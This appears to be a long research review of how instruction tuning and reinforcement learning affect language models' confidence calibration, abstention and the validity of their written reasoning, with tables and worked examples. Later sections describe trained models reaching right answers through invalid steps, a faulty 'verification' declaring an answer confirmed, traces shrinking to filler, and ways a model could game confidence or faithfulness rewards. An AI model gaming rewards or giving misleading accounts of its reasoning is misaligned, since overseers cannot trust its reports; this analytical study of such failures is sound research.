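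In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how instruction tuning, followed by RLHF, affected the calibration of LLaMA-7B, an early open model. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data worsened it further. The Alpaca examples, which were generated by another language model and closely resemble one another, did the most harm. RLHF caused no significant further harm.

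But this was a mild form of RLHF. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the reverse pattern in three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in a third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The result fits their theory, since supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, which may be why the narrow Alpaca data did so much harm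 in the earlier experiment.

The two studies also measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that answer was correct.

This second measure explains why base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on school mathematics. Suppose 30 of the 50 responses reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but confidence is only 60%. If this happens on every question, accuracy is 100% and the model is underconfident by 40 points. Training that makes 45 of the 50 responses agree on the right answer would raise confidence to 90% and improve calibration. Rising confidence is therefore evidence of harm only if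 it exceeds accuracy. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

The broadest of these comparisons is by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probability each model gave to each answer letter. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 when the tuned models received the question in the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. The increase varied greatly between models, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Because the tuned models had been through several kinds of training, the comparison cannot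 separate the effect of training on preferences from that of training on example responses.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the tuned models one answer option at a time, in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was in the model's turn, depending on how they measured it. The options were the same in both cases, and three quarters of them were wrong, so knowledge of the subject cannot explain the difference. Moving the option to the user's turn lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 without retraining. Part of the overconfidence is therefore tied to the model's role in the conversation, which suggests that tuning had not simply erased the model's ability to judge answers.

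### Confidence after RLVR

Ma and colleagues measured confidence during RLVR itself. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO for about 120 steps, using its "non-thinking" mode, in which it does not write long reasoning traces. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence with the positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. On average across five sets of problems, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. On the 2024 AIME alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

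These confidences are calculated from the probability of the text the model wrote, not from a stated estimate of its chance of being right. The formula in the paper multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If that is what was computed, a value of 0.88 would mean that the model writes the same solution, word for word, almost nine times out of ten. GRPO learns only from differences between traces, so it would have had very little to learn from. The reported value is more likely some average over tokens. In either case, the rise shows that the model's wording became more predictable, which is different from the model becoming more confident in its answer.

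The increase in overconfidence is also less certain than it looks. The ordinary ECE, averaged over the five sets, fell from 0.311 to 0.263 because the model became more accurate. By the paper's formula, the positive calibration error cannot exceed the ECE, since it adds up only some of the same terms, but the trained model's positive calibration error is higher than its ECE on all five sets. Ma and colleagues must have calculated it differently, perhaps by averaging only over the answers in overconfident bins. That average can rise while total overconfidence falls. They also trained a Llama model and a larger Qwen model with GRPO, and the ECE fell in nine of those ten comparisons.

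The clearest sign of harm is in discrimination. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence after each answer, the AUROC fell from 0.609 before training to 0.532 after, and it fell on all five sets. After training, the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372, so training would seem to have helped if judged by calibration alone. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its stated confidence averaged about 90% before training and 95% after.

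The AUROC of token probabilities fell much less, from 0.776 to 0.749, again averaged over the five sets. Some information about correctness therefore remained in the model's output probabilities but was not reflected in its stated confidence, as we would expect if the model registers some errors without reporting them. But the trained model was also wrong on fewer problems, and its remaining mistakes may have been harder to recognise. The experiment did not compare confidence on the same wrong answers before and after training.

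The results were the opposite for code, where GRPO raised the AUROC on three sets of programming problems, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. So RLVR did not consistently make confidence less informative, even within this one paper.

### Studies in which reasoning models did better

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered six sets of questions and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence.

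Higher accuracy alone does not explain the reasoning models' better confidence estimates. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when their answer was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they picked the closest one. But a missing answer is good evidence that the model's reasoning went wrong, so lowering its confidence is reasonable, even if 85% is still far too high.

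*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning by comparing three kinds of Qwen2.5 model: ordinary models, versions fine-tuned on traces from a stronger model, and versions given reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning. ECE was lower after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone in all twelve comparisons, which covered two model sizes and six sets of questions. AUROC was higher in nine and slightly lower in three. The largest AUROC gain was on AIME problems, where the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 0.813 to 0.928 although its accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

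Zeng and colleagues did find that AUPRC-N, a measure of how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, often got worse after fine-tuning on traces. They suggest that the remaining errors had become harder to separate from correct answers. However, a model that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of wrong answers, so this baseline falls as accuracy rises. On the AIME problems, it fell from about 0.90 to about 0.34 for the 32-billion-parameter model, while the model's own score fell only from 0.96 to 0.75, which is an improvement relative to guessing.

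Yoon and colleagues tested the same two 32-billion-parameter models, before and after reinforcement learning, and found smaller and less consistent changes. The AUROC rose on four of their six sets and fell on both mathematical ones. The ECE got slightly worse on both factual sets. Most of the advantage over the ordinary model was already there after fine-tuning on traces. The large gain on AIME problems may therefore not be typical of what reinforcement learning adds, even in mathematics.

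To find out why the reasoning models' confidence was better, Yoon and colleagues edited traces from one of them and asked it again for its answer and confidence. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 73% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
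| No trace | 70% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Expressions of doubt seem to lower the model's stated confidence without making it more informative. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking worsened both the model's calibration and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

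A trace that keeps only the parts supporting the final answer closely resembles a published solution, so this edit is a small test of how such text affects a model. When given a tidied version of its own reasoning, the model was much more overconfident and somewhat worse at recognising its mistakes. This shows that dead ends contain useful information, but because the experiment changed only what the model read, it doesn't show that training on tidy text removes the ability to use that information.

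Ordinary models also improved when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of exploratory reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.714 to 0.784, and GLM-4's rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Much of the difference between ordinary and reasoning models therefore comes from what they write before stating their confidence. Ordinary models can also use exploratory reasoning, but they seldom write it unprompted.

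*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) seems to contradict these findings. It reports that reasoning models are typically overconfident, often claiming more than 85% confidence when they are wrong, and that deeper reasoning makes this worse. But an overconfident reasoning model can still be better calibrated than a non-reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues also found that their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and that forcing them to reason for longer did not reliably help. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asking models to examine their own reasoning traces improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

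### Why the results differ

A few of the comparisons, all using stated confidence, show how much depends on the choice of models and questions.

| Study and questions | Models compared | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Yoon and colleagues, trivia | Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary and fine-tuned on traces | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
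| Zeng and colleagues, AIME | 32B model before and after reinforcement learning | 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.813 → 0.928 |
| Zeng and colleagues, hard factual questions | Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary and fine-tuned on traces | 0.625 → 0.719 | 0.622 → 0.613 |

One reason for the disagreement is the baseline. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, which are often badly calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, placed more than 80% of its trivia answers in just two confidence levels, around 85% and 95%. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an instruction-tuned model and still be worse calibrated than the base model both came from. The models fine-tuned on traces and the instruction-tuned models were trained separately from the same base models, so comparing them shows which training gives better calibrated confidence, but not how either changed the base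 models' calibration.

The length and style of the reasoning probably matter more. Ma and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens during training and used the non-thinking mode, while Zeng and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens. If useful confidence comes from trying alternatives in the reasoning trace, Ma and colleagues' model had little room to try them. GRPO could then make the model solve more problems and state higher confidence without giving it new evidence about which answers were wrong.

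The effects of training also depend on model size and subject. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reasoning traces made their smaller models worse calibrated on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning reversed part of the decline. Reasoning can expose an inconsistent calculation, but it is less likely to supply a missing date or name.

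The choice of measure explains only part of the conflict. Ma and colleagues' best-known result uses token probabilities, while the other studies use stated confidence, but the stated confidence of Ma and colleagues' model also became less informative. None of these experiments varies trace length, model size and subject separately, so the relative importance of these factors remains uncertain.

### Declining to answer

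Reasoning models did worse on abstention. Zeng and colleagues counted how often models declined to answer on two sets of factual questions.

| Models | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on traces | With added reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

The low counts appear as soon as the models are trained on traces, and reinforcement learning barely changes them, so outcome rewards cannot be the direct cause. DeepSeek-R1 also declined much less often than DeepSeek-V3, but R1 is not a direct continuation of V3. Tu and colleagues report the same counts as the other paper for DeepSeek and the 14-billion-parameter pair, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

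The ordinary models were mostly right to decline. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the smaller reasoning models were right 2% to 4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 11% of the time. The smaller models still stated high confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.7. However, the reasoning models came from base models, so they may never have learned to decline, rather than having lost the habit. The ordinary models learned it from general instruction tuning.

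A small change in training can make models much more likely to decline questions that have no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that, after ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, models declined unanswerable questions less than 10% of the time on most test sets. When the training data included 10% generated, unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the problems in a human-written unanswerable set, up from 1% with ordinary training. Models trained on this mixture also learned to decline unanswerable questions outside mathematics, generally with a modest loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

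Such a large change from a small addition to the data suggests that the model could already recognise many unanswerable questions, or could quickly learn to, but that its training had not rewarded it for pointing them out. The 1% and the 81% come from two ways of training, so the gap between them does not measure how much of this ability ordinary training had removed. Recognising that a problem lacks necessary information is also easier than noticing an invalid step in a long derivation, because the defect is in the question before the reasoning starts.

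### Rewarding the confidence itself

If ordinary rewards give a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, the obvious remedy is to add one. RLCR, a method that Ma and colleagues tested against their own, adds a Brier-score term to the reward. In its simplest form,

reward = r − (c − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of being right.

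| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The accurate statement receives the highest reward. The reward also increases when the model can distinguish its stronger answers from its weaker ones. If it can tell that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance, it can state those numbers instead of 60% every time, which cuts the average penalty from 0.24 to 0.15. Unlike an ordinary outcome reward, this one directly rewards the model for recognising a wrong answer, even if it cannot repair the reasoning.

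The term also shifts the incentive from hard problems towards easier ones. If a model always states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Raising p from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the reward, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, while a plain outcome reward would add 0.10 in either case. In Ma and colleagues' tests, when both models had to state their confidence, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on the two AIME sets and more accurate on the three easier ones. This fits the calculation, although GRPO rescales the rewards and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

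Ma and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on the conflict in their Proposition 4.2. It is a conflict between two gradients, the directions in which training would change the model to improve accuracy and to improve calibration. Their measure of how well these directions agree is

−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(r, c),

where ℓ is the penalty for miscalibration. For an overconfident model, the derivative ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. The result is therefore negative, meaning that the two goals conflict, whenever confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Oddly, this makes the conflict vanish for a model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness, and grow as the confidence becomes more informative. Together with the proof's neglect of rising accuracy, this makes the conflict a weak explanation for the trade-off.

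DCPO, the method Ma and colleagues built on this idea, is more successful than the argument for it. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence. The reasoning tokens receive the usual reward for a right answer, and only the confidence tokens receive a reward for confidence. The confidence reward depends on how far the stated confidence is from a target. The target is the average of the share of right answers in the group and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If five of eight answers are right, the target is 0.81 for each right answer and 0.31 for each wrong one.

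The table shows the results for stated confidence on mathematics. Accuracy and ECE are averages over five sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.435 | 0.566 | 0.674 | 0.612 |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.372 | 0.475 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| RLCR | 57% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 | 0.621 |
| DCPO | 61% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.951 |
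| DCPO, group share only | 61% | 0.209 | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.836 |

The ECE fell to 0.128, from 0.435 in the untrained model and 0.372 with GRPO. RLCR and DCPO both make confidence a better guide to which answers are right. They improve the AUROC, which would not change if the model had only learned to state lower numbers. Separating the two rewards also seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

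DCPO had low ECE in experiments, but its reward does not guarantee this. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives calibrated confidence if the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. But DCPO's reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which does not meet this condition. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts and cannot tell which ones. The targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average distance from the target is 0.24 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 80%, so the reward favours overconfidence.

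Ma and colleagues also tried to repair the model's confidence after GRPO without retraining it. They trained a small separate classifier to predict correctness from the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and its average AUROC was only 0.575. They conclude that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representations, but the classifier's input did not include those representations. The simple confidence score calculated from the same model's token probabilities reached 0.749, so the classifier's low AUROC is better evidence that the classifier was weak than that the model had lost information.

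It is harder to tell how much of the improvement reflects self-monitoring. In the last row of the table, every answer to a given problem had the same target, so the targets gave the model no signal for telling right answers from wrong ones. This version still reached an AUROC between 0.836 and 0.874, probably largely by learning which problems were hard. When the target also reflected whether the individual answer was correct, the AUROC rose further on the two AIME sets but not on MATH-500. This gain is the only hint that the model was recognising its own failed attempts, and it is based on 60 problems. A more direct test would compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same problem.

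## Training experiments on the validity of written reasoning

A model's confidence is only indirect evidence about its reasoning. Researchers have also trained models on flawed traces, on outcome rewards and on rewards for approval, then checked how the models solved problems and whether their written steps were valid. Many of these models reached correct answers through steps that did not support those answers. A model could detect a bad step internally and still continue, so an invalid trace alone does not show that self-monitoring has failed.

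### Imitating damaged traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Each solution began with exploratory thoughts and ended with a tidy final version. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the same text, or with solutions that ended in wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of problems.

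| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Thoughts in shuffled order | 56.1% |
| Thoughts replaced with ones from other problems | 44.5% |
| Thoughts deleted, finished solution kept | 49.5% |

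Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. A solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of valid steps. And when 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears in a given position 37% of the time (30% because it wasn't replaced and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies and wrote the most likely digit would still calculate correctly. When all the digits are random, the model can't learn the right ones from them, which may explain why accuracy collapses as the share of replaced digits rises from 70% to 100%.

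Training on finished solutions alone made the model less accurate than no training. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. Accuracy fell on all four test sets, including a drop from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH-500. This resembles the harm that correct-looking text might do. But the original model hardly ever wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", so the training had almost no visible self-correction to remove. Accuracy may have fallen simply because the new solutions were worse than the ones the model already wrote.

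One short solution that Li and colleagues print shows how such text can pass over a failure. The problem asks for how many integers n the expression

√[(log(n²) − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)]

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The solution requires the denominator to be positive, which gives n > 1000, and then requires the numerator not to be negative, which gives 1 ≤ n ≤ 100. It states that these conditions contradict each other. The mistake is in the first condition, since a fraction is also positive when its numerator and denominator are both negative. Instead of going back to it, the solution drops the condition on the denominator and answers 100. The right answer is 901: n = 1 and every integer from 100 to 999. Here the text itself reports that something has gone wrong, and the report has no effect on the reasoning.

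The model trained on shuffled thoughts had the opposite fault. It learned to use self-correction words such as "Alternatively" and "Wait", but not when to use them. More than 92% of its responses began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider.

### Traces that a program can check

Li and colleagues measured accuracy but did not check whether the trained models' own steps were valid. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace either adds a cell to the list or marks one as explored.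 The checker replays these operations and rejects a trace if, for example, it enters a wall, explores a cell that is not on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

One model learned from 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. It solved 80% of new mazes of this kind, and 98% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. A second model learned from 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. It solved 56%, and 81% of its correct answers had valid traces. So even models trained only on valid traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid one. This happened more often on harder problems. In a separate experiment, the test mazes needed longer searches than any in training, and only about half of the correct answers to the hardest ones had valid traces.

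This standard is strict, because one wrong operation invalidates a whole trace. If traces are 400 operations long, an error rate of one in 2,000 operations would leave 82% of them valid, and a rate of one in 500 would leave 45%.

Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between problems, so that each maze came with a search trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original one. The resulting text has the format of a derivation and a right answer, but the derivation has no logical connection to the answer. Models trained on it never produced a valid trace, yet they solved 83% of the loop-free mazes and 89% of the random-wall ones, more than the models trained on genuine traces. Writing some trace clearly helped, since a model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10%. It is unclear why an irrelevant trace helps. When Valmeekam and colleagues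 swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew. This suggested to them that consistent training text matters more than correct text.

They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. For the model that had learned from genuine traces of loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and trace validity rose slightly. The results were very different for the model trained on random-wall mazes. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

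| GRPO checkpoint | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes | Mazes solved with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

Up to checkpoint 70, the validity rate fell while the model solved more mazes with valid traces than before and many more with invalid ones. After that, the number solved with valid traces fell by more than a quarter while total accuracy kept rising. The same pattern appears on two other types of maze. The drop after checkpoint 70 is a real decline in the validity of what the model wrote. It cannot come from the model attempting harder problems, because the test mazes stayed the same.

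The result is consistent with the theorem of Wen, Liu and colleagues, under which GRPO favours valid reasoning when valid traces are more likely to end in right answers. The swapped-trace models could solve these mazes without a valid written search, so validity may bring little or no extra reward. GRPO raised the swapped-trace model's accuracy on loop-free mazes to 99.5% but left its trace validity at 0%. Mathematics done in words may differ, because a long calculation is harder to carry out without writing it down correctly. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, and found largely similar effects of genuine and swapped traces, but the task was still maze-solving.

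A* follows fixed rules and never has to retract an operation. The training data therefore contained no examples of noticing an error, and the experiment could not show whether the models would have learned from such examples.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

In the school-mathematics experiments in *Physics of Language Models*, models pretrained on mistakes followed by corrections solved more problems than models pretrained on error-free solutions. This is compatible with the finding that irrelevant traces work as well as valid ones, because a correction marks a particular step as wrong and shows what should replace it, while an irrelevant trace does neither. Errors in training text can thus be useful if the text identifies them. The higher accuracy does not prove that the models became better at detecting errors, since they might have learned to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

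An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* used probes to find where such mistakes come from. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and solved generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. At each point, the probes tested whether the model's activations marked a quantity as ready to compute and as necessary for the answer. When a model made a mistake, its activations had usually marked the first wrong quantity as ready or necessary when it was not. The probes could predict some mistakes before the model wrote the first step of its solution.

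This result shows that the model's activations agreed with its mistake, but it isn't evidence of self-monitoring. The researchers could identify the mistake because they had the correct label for every quantity and could compare it with the probe's output. To monitor itself, the model would need a further signal that separates such states from correct ones without those labels.

### Right answers with invalid steps

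In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward and collected four responses, written in ordinary mathematical text, to each of 170 problems. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training looked for responses with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six types.

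| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
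| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The division by x − 1 in the derivation about (x − 1)(x − 3) is an example of the most common type of flaw. Overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions differ in that every line may be true and only the justification is missing. To find these flaws, a model would have to check whether the argument establishes the claim, not just whether the calculations are correct.

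One geometry problem shows how a wrong method can persist. A process P reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. Applying P six times to an unknown point S₀ gives S₆ = (−7, −1), and the task is to find S₀. The outcome-trained model reasoned as follows.

1. Undoing the reflection in the y-axis gives (7, −1), which it labelled S₅.
2. Undoing the upward move gives (7, −3), which it labelled S₄.
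3. Undoing the reflection in the x-axis gives (7, 3), which it labelled S₃.
4. The same three operations again give (−7, 3), (−7, 1) and (−7, −1), which it labelled S₂, S₁ and S₀.

All three operations together undo one application of P, so the point in line 3 is really S₅. The model undid P twice instead of six times. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still right because applying P twice returns every point to where it started, so undoing it any even number of times gives the same result. The model doesn't mention this in its solution. If the problem had involved five applications, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

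Mang and colleagues were most interested in miracle steps, where the right result appears without a derivation. To test whether the model could have had the answer already, they made it answer without reasoning and searched for its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. They think the model memorised many answers during pretraining, but acknowledge the evidence is only correlational.

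Informed guessing could explain part of it. One of their examples is an AIME problem about how many numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The answer is 809, which is close to two fifths of 2024, and the model's candidates included 1012, 675, 506 and 404, which are roughly a half, third, quarter and fifth. A model that has remembered or guessed a likely answer can reach it even if the derivation is invalid, and an outcome reward then reinforces the whole trace.

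Mang and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base again with these scores in place of the outcome reward. They measured the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. It was 26.7% for the outcome-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

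Rubric rewards led to fewer invalid arguments than outcome rewards did. Because these figures compare only the two trained models, they don't show whether outcome rewards made the base model's arguments worse.

Gemini was used in both the training and the judging, but this should not bias the comparison between the two models much. When Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators, Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed. It also flagged 93 that people accepted, so about a quarter of its objections were unfounded. These errors inflate the counts of flawed solutions, but the proportion was similar for both models.

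The rubric-trained model's solution to the problem about P contains a valid derivation followed by a faulty check. The model correctly showed that applying P twice changes nothing and concluded that S₀ = S₆. It then added a section headed "Verification", in which it worked through all six applications. There it gave S₃ as (7, 1), when the correct point is (7, 3). Applying P to (7, 1) gives (−7, 1), but the model wrote the expected (−7, −1) and ended by declaring the answer confirmed. Mang and colleagues class this as a slip that did not affect the answer. But although the model had been rewarded for better arguments, its verification was not working as a check, since the answer passed only because two errors cancelled out.

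### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A miracle step suggests that the answer came from somewhere other than the written argument. Yu and colleagues measured this possibility directly. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts a trace off after k tokens and forces the model to answer at that point. If p_k is the probability the model then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then

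CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the eventual answer has a probability of 5% throughout the first half of the trace and 95% from then on. The CIR is 0.36 if the logarithms are to base 2. If the probability is 95% from the first token, the CIR is 0, because the trace made no difference to the answer.

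The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is meant to test whether a trace is complete enough for a reader to reach the answer without seeing the question. Yu and colleagues deleted the final answer from the trace and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out by following what remained, once with the original question and once without it. A trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

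Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B on the same tasks, its reasoning trace for one type of number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's instructions.

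Many of these tasks apparently did not require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than those trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. On difficult competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. With a larger model, SR generally rose on the puzzles as well. Outcome rewards therefore seem to preserve useful written reasoning where the model needs it to get the answer.

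Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. In an example that Yu and colleagues use to illustrate the improvement in mathematics, the trained model reaches the right answer through incorrect geometry. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After RLVR, the model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The first two points are outside the region, but the triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5. Before training, the model's trace ended without finding the corners. The trace after training is longer, more concrete and easy to follow to the right answer.

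Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few expert traces before RLVR, using eight tasks on which both measures had been close to 0. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the traces, and the model learned to imitate their reasoning but not their final answers. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised CIR at the end of RLVR from about 0.05 to about 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Even two or eight examples were enough to stop the decline in SR. With larger numbers of examples, accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. So imitating good traces first can improve the results of outcome training, at least for a model that would otherwise seldom write a useful trace.

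The second repair adds one of the measures to the reward,

reward = r_out + α · SR or reward = r_out + β · CIR,

where r_out is the outcome reward and α and β are weights. Each addition raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could earn the SR reward cheaply by repeating the question in its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with such repetitions removed, and still found an improvement. A related worry applies to CIR, since a model could raise it by giving its answer a low probability until the end of the trace, even if it could have answered at once. And the derivation about (x − 1)(x − 3) could score well on both measures in spite of its invalid division, because the answer depends on the written steps and a reader who follows them will also get 4. These repairs make traces more informative, which helps anyone looking for errors, but they do not reward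 the model for finding one.

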